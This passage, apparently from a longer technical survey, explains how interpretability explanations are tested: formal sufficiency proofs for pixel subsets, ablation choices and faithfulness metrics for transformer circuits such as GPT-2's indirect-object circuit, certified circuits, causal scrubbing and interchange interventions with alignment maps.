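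The features in S keep their values from x, and the rest take their values from z. A small example from their paper shows how a proof can cover infinitely many cases. On the input (0, 1, 1), a network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If the last two features stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, adding up the smallest and largest possible contributions bounds the class 1 score between 15 and 22 and the class 2 score between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of the first feature in that interval can change the answer.

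Sampling can miss rare failures. Suppose a model changes its answer only when 20 dropped pixels, each black or white, form one particular pattern. Random filling would produce that pattern about once in a million tries. Anchors, an early method of this kind from *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), therefore guarantees only that the answer probably stays the same on most inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

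Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked the subsets from Anchors and from SIS, the pixel-removal method behind the overinterpretation results. On handwritten digits, 25% of the Anchors subsets and 22% of the SIS subsets were formally sufficient. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS.

However, a proof and a noise test often cover different replacements. To keep the problem manageable, researchers usually let each dropped pixel change only slightly, whereas the noise test replaces it completely. A set can pass either test and fail the other. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, show how much the replacement matters. They tested subsets from three methods on handwritten digits, and measured how often the label survived:

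| Method | Worst small change found | Random values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

The first column comes from a search for harmful changes of at most 0.12 per pixel, so it is not a proof either. Anyone who tried only small changes or random values would have judged these subsets reliable, but most failed when zeros replaced the other pixels.

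Proofs also take a long time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* starts from the full image and tries to remove each feature in turn, which requires a new proof every time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the work by merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original too, though the reverse doesn't hold. This cut the time by 36% to 56%, but an explanation still took about two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign, against less than a second with Anchors.

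The result of this search is *subset-minimal*, meaning that removing anything more would make it insufficient, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a model answers "yes" if pixel 1 is on or if pixels 2 and 3 are both on, and the input has all three on. Pixels 2 and 3 form a subset-minimal set, but pixel 1 is sufficient by itself. Finding the smallest set is intractable for neural networks in general. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) identifies an exception in neural additive models, which process each feature separately and add up the results.

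On handwritten digits, *EXP-CAM*'s masks kept 1% to 2% of the pixels, while formal explanations kept large parts of each digit. Formal explanations are larger partly because they have to withstand every allowed change, so the difference in size is not evidence for Suhail and colleagues' view that the smaller masks are more faithful. The proof behind a formal explanation covers only the label, however, and allows the activations to change freely.

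### Checks to ask for

Researchers who claim that a simplified input makes the model do the same computation should report the distance at each layer, divided by the size of that layer's activations. Two reference values make these distances easier to interpret: the distance between two unrelated photographs, as in the work on metamers, and the distance between the original and a different photograph with the same label. If a photograph of another EntleBucher is as close to the original as the simplified input is, the match may reflect only the shared label.

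They should also try several backgrounds, such as black, the average colour, a blurred version of the image, noise and pieces of other photographs. At least one should be of a kind not used to make the mask. Photographic backgrounds need care, since a second animal in the background could reasonably change the answer.

The outline of the mask can also reveal the answer. If everything except the dog is blacked out, the edge of the mask still has the shape of a dog, and replacing the black with noise doesn't hide that shape. Filling the dog-shaped region with a flat colour tests for this. If the model still answers "dog", the outline is providing at least some of the evidence.

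Random masks of equal size show whether any 5% of the image would work as well. For compact masks, a fair control is the same shape moved elsewhere in the image. Beating this control is only a minimum requirement, since the meaningless subsets of CIFAR-10 images beat random ones by about 85 percentage points.

The most direct test of the claim is to ablate each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) in turn, record how much the label's logit falls for the photograph and for the explanation, and compare the two lists. Suppose ablating one channel lowers the logit by 3 for the whole photograph and by 0.2 for the explanation. The original answer then depended on a channel that has little effect on the answer for the explanation, even if the average distance between the two inputs' activations is small. *EXP-CAM* includes diagrams of the "circuit" for each input,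 but these rank channels mainly by how active they are and by the weights and gradients that connect them, and a very active channel may have little effect on the answer.

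## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the model

Researchers can test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves as before. The replacement values matter as much as the fill colour does in a masked photograph. Depending on how researchers overwrite the rest of the model, the same circuit can appear to outperform the whole model or to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

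### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the logits. They patched the output of each attention head to find the ones that directly affected the answer, then looked for the heads that affected those. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the groups do the following:

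| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Use that information at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | Send the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| Subject-inhibition | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
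| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences. Setting the outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average as a constant. The similar sentences contained three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Averaging over them removes the information that a name occurs twice, but keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept the information about repetition, since they all repeat a name.

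Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running. The model could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M) the same average for the whole model. The symbol ∖ means "without". Wang and colleagues defined three criteria:

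faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit

minimality: for every component v in the circuit, |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large for some K

The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so F(C) was 3.10, or 87% of the model's score. This percentage uses a logit difference of zero as its baseline. A more general formula, of the same form as the share of loss recovered, uses F(∅), the logit difference with everything ablated:

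normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If F(∅) is 0, the normalised faithfulness is 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. If the replacement activations instead came from sentences with the two names swapped, the fully ablated model might score the wrong name 3.56 higher than the right one, making F(∅) −3.56. A circuit that still scored 3.10 would then have a normalised faithfulness of (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56) = 0.94, although its score would still be 0.46 below the model's.

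A faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to produce the model's full logit difference of 4. The first circuit alone scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion detects the missing circuit by ablating the first one in both the explanation and the full model. The explanation then scores 0 because nothing is left of it, while the model still scores 4 by using the second circuit.

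The same example shows why minimality also needs a set K. If the explanation includes both circuits, removing one component from the first doesn't change the score, because the second circuit is enough to produce it. Once we have ablated the second circuit, removing that component lowers the score from 4 to 0, which shows that the component matters.

GPT-2 has such backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

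Checking completeness exactly would mean testing 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole groups of heads, and finally a greedy search for the worst subset. The first two methods found only small gaps, but the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore failed the hardest of the three completeness tests. It passed the minimality test, which required only that each head change the score by at least 1% of the original for some choice of K.

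They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. It was more faithful by this measure, with a gap from the model of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, so choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led a researcher to the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict that repeating both names would cause the model to make more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra sentence about John the share was 0.4%. The full model evidently uses the mechanism, even though Nainani and colleagues found that the isolated circuit handled such sentences.

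### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, noise, an average, or activations from another prompt |
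| Token positions | Every position, or only the ones that the explanation specifies |
| Direction | Damage a run on a normal prompt, or repair a run on an altered one |
| Set | Overwrite the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A node is a component such as a head, and an edge is a connection from one component to another. Suppose head A sends information to heads B and C, but the explanation includes only the connection to B. Ablating nodes leaves A's output intact, so C still receives it. Ablating edges cuts the connection to C, which fits the explanation better. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Causal scrubbing uses path ablation to resample activations under a hypothesis.

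What counts as a good result depends on both the direction and the set. Damaging everything outside the circuit should leave performance intact, while damaging the circuit itself should eliminate it. We can also run the model on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations, which should bring back the right answer. This last test is easier to pass than it looks, because the restored activations can also reach the output through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

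Miller and colleagues varied the test of the indirect-object circuit. The original 87% came from replacing node activations with averages, at the token positions the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages generally lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches the explanation, gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit's output usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model's does.

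The score also rose as more sentences went into the average, and it was higher when the giver's name came first. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives a higher figure. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, the first method gives 3.3/4.1 = 80%. The second averages 75% and 300%, giving 188%.

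The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average hides large mismatches here too.

### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether only one of these methods is correct, using tiny transformers compiled from known programs so that the algorithm was already known. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It uses one connection only to give an attention head the position of each token.

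This connection carries token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its activations with those from another input of that length therefore changes nothing the program uses, so the connection doesn't belong to the circuit. Replacing them with zero destroys the position information, and the connection then does belong. An earlier study concluded that three automatic methods failed to find the correct circuit, but it compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation, while the methods had searched by swapping in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for that kind of ablation instead, all three methods, each ablating edges or approximating the effect of doing so, recovered it perfectly.

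In the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests whether a circuit can predict both that a name should come next and which name it should be. If the rest of the model's activations are instead replaced with their averages over similar sentences, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the test covers only which name the circuit predicts. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a score on one is not evidence about the other.

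Other choices in the test follow from the explanation. If the explanation specifies edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should distinguish between those positions. By these standards, the well-known 87% score is not the most relevant one for the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

### What the benchmarks settled

Methods for finding circuits usually rank a model's components, which leaves the researcher to decide how many to keep. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, avoids that choice by scoring circuits of many sizes. It uses two measures, where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges:

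CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task better, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when their performance is closer to the full model's. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at half of the sizes and 1 at the rest, while method B's have 0.8 at that same half and 1 at the rest. Method A has the better CPR, at 1.2 against 0.9, but method B has the better CMD, at 0.1 against 0.2.

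*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore the better measure for claims that a circuit computes the same thing as the model. However, it compares only how strongly the circuit and the model favour the right answer, and f(k) still depends on the choice of ablation.

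Researchers also disagree about CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it penalises methods for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. These components have large effects, so a good method includes them in even its smallest circuits, where they lower faithfulness. This is a fair objection to using CMD to rank methods, but CMD is still right about the circuits, because a small circuit dominated by negative name movers does behave differently from the model.

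### Changing the model to fit the circuit

A circuit can also fit well because someone has changed the model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this deliberately, to get circuits small enough to test exhaustively. The method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, and replace what they carried with activations from a matching prompt that has a different answer.
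3. Train a small set of added weights until the model's outputs, using only the remaining edges, are close to the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, the circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unaltered models. EAP-IG estimates the importance of edges from gradients and generally does best on the *MIB* benchmark. The condensed circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average. The same search without any training found larger circuits in 29 combinations, so the reduction came mainly from changing the weights.

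The circuit now belongs to a retrained model, and agreement with that model is not agreement with the original. Senthil Kumar therefore measured both:

| Median KL divergence | From the retrained model | From the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed circuits, all runs | 0.088 | 0.215 |
| Condensed circuit, indirect-object task in GPT-2 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Circuit found without training, same task | – | 0.50 |

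A researcher who looked only at the retrained model would have underestimated the typical divergence by more than half. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. On the indirect-object task, the condensed circuit was much closer to the original than a circuit of equal accuracy found without training. But that comparison favours condensation, because the condensed circuit was trained directly to minimise its divergence from the original model.

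A circuit can produce the same outputs as the model through different steps. The condensed circuit for the indirect-object task has 24 heads, of which 17 are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Senthil Kumar patched the signal from the subject-inhibition heads and checked whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. It did in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the circuit found without training, and 64.5% for the unaltered model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the account more closely than the unaltered model does, even though the account describes the unaltered model. Senthil Kumar cautions that circuit size may affect the comparison, and describes the result as a sufficient part of the mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

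The circuits that EAP-IG found in the original models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' edges, compared with 8% expected by chance. Training seems to have concentrated the behaviour in connections that were already important, but we can't tell from the overlap whether those connections still compute the same thing.

Nineteen of the smaller circuits had at most 13 edges, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that was accurate enough, but one had kept 12 edges when 3 would have been enough. The results still depended on the ablation. When averages replaced the activations from matching prompts, accuracy at completing Python function documentation fell to zero in circuits from two models but stayed at 92% in one from a third.

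### Circuits with a proof

All of these tests use a finite number of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with the model on every input in a continuous region. They call a circuit *input-robust* if

for all z in Z, |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at constant values, and δ is the tolerance. The region Z contains every image that differs from at least one of a few chosen images by at most ε at every pixel.

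Existing verification software proves statements about one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed the same input to both, and use the software to try to prove that the difference between their outputs never exceeds δ.

Giving the network and the circuit the same input also lets us prove a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and computes 2 ReLU(x) + 0.1 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the circuit keeps only the first term. Because both receive the same x, the first terms cancel and the difference is 0.1 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.05. If we bounded each output separately, we could only show that the difference is at most 2.05, since the network's output lies between 0 and 2.05 and the circuit's between 0 and 2.

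A proof of input-robustness still depends on the constant values outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a *patching-robust* circuit. For each chosen image x, it satisfies

for all z in Z, |f_C(x, with h(z) outside the circuit) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

where h(z) stands for the activations that the components outside the circuit have on input z. For this proof, the full network runs on z and passes those activations to the copy, which runs on x. The proof covers every replacement value that can arise from an input in Z, where most ablations try one value or a small sample. It deals with only one of the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, and it doesn't cover replacement values from outside the region.

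### How often the untested inputs matter

Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small vision networks, including one that processes runway images to help steer a taxiing aircraft. They started with the full network, went through its neurons or filters once, and removed each one if the circuit stayed within the tolerance without it. The sampling version checked the tolerance only on a batch of three images, while the certified version required a proof for the whole region around them. The parts in the table are neurons for the digit network and filters for the others.

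| Images | Parts in the network | Parts kept, sampling | Parts kept, certified | Sampling circuits that held across the region | Time, sampling | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

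All of the certified circuits held across the region, as the method guarantees. For patching, all of the certified circuits also held for every replacement value in the region, compared with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages. The certified patching circuits took up to 90 minutes to find. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the patching-robust circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

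The low percentages for sampling may partly reflect the very small sample of three images. Checking more points in the region would probably have exposed some of the failures. The search also keeps removing parts until it can remove no more within the tolerance, so the final circuit is likely to be close to the limit, where a small change in the input can push it past the tolerance.

The percentages also depend on how the match between circuit and model is measured. For the digits, 19.2% of the sampling circuits held when the correct label's logit could differ by up to 2, as in the main experiment. When Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to keep at least half of the model's original lead over the second-placed label, 73.0% held. When they limited the difference in every logit to 4, 6.0% held.

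Larger regions make certified circuits less useful as simplifications. With ε = 0.005, the digit circuits kept an average of 14.5 of the 31 neurons. With ε = 0.05, they kept 28.8, nearly the whole network.

These proofs show that the outputs agree within small regions around a few images, for networks with between 8 and 72 removable parts. For the three classifiers, the main results cover only the correct label's logit, so another label's logit could still be higher. A proof for one handwritten 7 doesn't extend to a 7 in different handwriting. It also doesn't show that the components play the same role in the full network as in the circuit. If several circuits pass, like the tied subcircuits of the small XOR network, the proofs give no basis for choosing between them. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models, and transformers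 remain difficult for it.

### Four grades of minimality

A small circuit is easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six parts that receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines the parts with XOR, written ⊕, so two equal parts cancel:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ for every input.

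| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes the answer, but it isn't locally minimal, because removing v₆ changes nothing. The first five parts are locally minimal, since removing any one of them leaves another part uncancelled or loses x₂. Hadad and colleagues, however, use these five as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

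The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why testing one part at a time isn't enough. Removing only v₂ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₃ as well leaves x₂, which is right. The circuit v₂, v₄ needs both of its parts, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It is therefore subset-minimal, but as with sets of pixels, that doesn't make it the smallest, since v₁ alone also computes x₂.

Stronger grades of minimality take more checks, which matters when each check is a proof. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Going through the parts repeatedly until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size.

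One pass through the parts is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, where v₁ alone is faithful but adding v₂ breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that input-robustness and patching-robustness together are monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must also occur on some single input there. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, it fails if one neuron computes x and another computes −x, since each can equal 1 on some input in the region but no single input makes both equal 1.

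Under monotonicity, we can also search for the smallest faithful circuit without testing every circuit. If removing a set of parts from the full network breaks it, every faithful circuit contains at least one part from that set. Suppose removing a and b together breaks the network, and so does removing b and c together. Any faithful circuit then contains b, or both a and c, so the smallest candidate is b alone. If a proof shows that this candidate is faithful, it is the smallest faithful circuit. If not, its size is still a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and finding more such sets can raise that limit.

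### Proofs that use an explanation

A second kind of proof tests an explanation by how much it helps show that the original model performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then tried to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

Running the model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof might then only need to compare the attention between the 2,016 pairs of numbers and check that the model copies each number correctly. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves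 out.

An explanation that misses part of the mechanism therefore gives a weaker bound. If the model is 99.9% accurate and a short proof guarantees 95%, the explanation has captured most of what matters for accuracy, but if the proof guarantees only 10%, the explanation has missed a lot. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade an explanation's faithfulness, and reported preliminary evidence that better understanding allows shorter proofs. The proof's length also has to count, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

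These proofs guarantee the accuracy of the original model and test the explanation only indirectly. They do not compare the outputs of a circuit and a model, as the proofs of Hadad and colleagues do. The test also gives an explanation no credit for predicting the model's mistakes, which an account of what the model computes should predict.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves many small remainders with no pattern that a short proof could use. Suppose there are 100 of them, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent and evenly spread, their sum is typically about 0.06 in size, but a proof has to allow for a sum as large as 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model is almost certainly correct, but the proof can't show it.

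Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer transformers without MLPs, and their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that the method can assess any explanation of a model's causal mechanism, however researchers found it, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations, which include the modular addition learned by the Clock and Pizza networks. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case. This would keep errors from building up but would no longer rule out rare failures.

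## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping activations

A circuit shows which components matter but not what each one computes. To claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, a researcher must also say which activations represent which of the algorithm's variables. Swapping activations between inputs tests this claim, because the algorithm predicts which swaps should change the answer and which should not.

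### Swaps that should change nothing

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher believes that it adds a and b first, and that one neuron holds a + b. The inputs (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 7) both have a + b = 5. If the researcher is right, the network should still output 8 for the first input when that neuron's activation is replaced with its activation from the second. If the network instead adds b and c first and keeps a in that neuron, it would output 2 + (4 + 3) = 9.

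Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022 by an AI safety research group, turned this check into a general method. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis by three things: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a list of which steps correspond. The hypothesis then permits two kinds of swap:

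1. If an activation stands for a variable, researchers may replace it with the activation from any input that gives the variable the same value.
2. If an activation is supposed to be irrelevant, they may replace it with the activation from any input at all.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a network checks whether either of its first two numbers is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, so its activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so the values it receives for them can come from other inputs. Chan and colleagues redraw the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input, then make as many of the swaps allowed by the hypothesis as they can in a single run. If the hypothesis is accurate, the network's average performance should stay about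 the same.

They prefer swaps to zeros or averages partly because a constant value can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose a model trained with dropout has learned to use a backup whenever component M outputs zero. Zeroing M triggers the backup, so performance barely falls. Swapping in M's activation from another input supplies wrong information without triggering the backup, so performance falls more.

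### Brackets, induction and the loss recovered

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance and to the induction heads of a two-layer language model without MLPs. They recommend starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while monitoring how much of the model's performance remains.

For example, a broad hypothesis about the bracket checker might be that a head's output depends on the whole string. This permits swaps only between identical strings, so it passes automatically. A more specific hypothesis might be that the output depends only on whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The head's activations on "()()" and "))((" should then be interchangeable, and some other component has to detect that the second string closes brackets before opening them. A high score is therefore impressive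 only if the hypothesis permitted many swaps that could have lowered it.

Both case studies report the share of loss recovered. The baseline is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, which is higher than the loss from an uninformed guess. Suppose a model answers balanced yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.01, and shuffling raises it to about 2.31. If the swaps destroyed all the information and left a model that always answered 50/50, its loss would be 0.69, and the share recovered would still be (2.31 − 0.69)/(2.31 − 0.01), or 70%. The researchers call the percentage an arithmetic aid that is not very meaningful as a fraction.

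Researchers compare average loss rather than the output on each input to avoid having to explain random noise in the model's behaviour, but the average loss can be the same even when the answers differ. Comparing outputs wouldn't catch every mistake either. Suppose three components contribute s, s and −s to the output, and the hypothesis includes only the first. If the other two take their activations from the same random input, they cancel and the output is exactly right. If they take them from different inputs, they no longer cancel, and the test detects the omission. The result therefore depends on whether researchers sample activations for the omitted components together or separately.

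Chan and colleagues state that passing the test doesn't guarantee a good hypothesis. One reason is that the test only checks whether permitted swaps leave the answer unchanged. If someone correctly hypothesizes that one neuron holds a + b, but wrongly adds that an idle neuron holds it too, no permitted swap will expose the error, because the idle neuron doesn't affect the answer.

### Swaps that should change the answer

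In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher uses the proposed algorithm to predict the result of patching. They set one of the algorithm's variables to the value it takes on a second input and work out the algorithm's new answer. They then make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it gives the same answer.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the first input and (4, 5, 1) as the second. If a + b comes from the second input and c from the first, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows three networks that all add correctly, each with two hidden neurons:

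| First neuron | Second neuron | Answer after swapping the first | Answer after swapping the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | c | 12 | 4 |
| a | b + c | 9 | 7 |
| 4(a + b) − 3c | 3(a + b) + 4c | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Only the first network has a neuron that behaves like a + b. But one pair of inputs isn't enough to show this. If the second input were (4, 5, 6), swapping b + c in the second network would also give 12, because 1 + 11 happens to equal 9 + 3.

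Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This score needs a baseline. If the variable can only be "yes" or "no", about half of random pairs will share its value. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a swap that does nothing counts as correct on all of them.

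In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, this test is part of a general theory. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if, for every allowed intervention,

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention

The theory treats patching, ablation and causal scrubbing as special cases, which makes it easier to compare what each one tests.

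### Finding a variable spread across neurons

The third network in the table does contain a + b, but spread across both neurons. To swap it, we have to separate it from c, using the weights to undo the mixture:

a + b = (4h₁ + 3h₂)/25, c = (4h₂ − 3h₁)/25

For the first input, the neurons hold (3, 21), which converts to a + b = 3 and c = 3. For the second, they hold (33, 31), which converts to a + b = 9 and c = 1. Replacing the first input's a + b with 9 and converting back gives (27, 39). The network's output is (h₁ + 7h₂)/25, which is now 12, as the algorithm predicts.

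The conversion is called an *alignment map*, and it must be invertible so that the changed values can go back into the network. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns the map by gradient descent until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs. The map is usually a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The map above is also a rotation, apart from a factor of 5.

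Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a successful use of DAS on a task from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether the pairs show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical squares matches a pair of identical circles because the objects within each pair are the same. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these two results, but a rotation of the activations revealed the results.

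### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation can only do so much, but a more flexible alignment map may do the algorithm's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
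2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first relabels the activations so that every coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. One coordinate can then stand for a + b, since the input determines the sum.

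The swap combines the first coordinate for (4, 5, 1) with the others for (1, 2, 3), giving a set of coordinates that no input produces. The map can therefore send it to any unused activations, and the proof uses ones that make the network output 12. It does the same for every other combination. The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs, so a network that adds b and c first passes the test for adding a and b first.

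Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. On the task with two pairs of objects, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons and compared rotations with nonlinear maps made from small invertible networks. With rotations, accuracy for the natural algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the judgements are easier to find in earlier layers. But with nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about where the judgements are. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on untrained networks.

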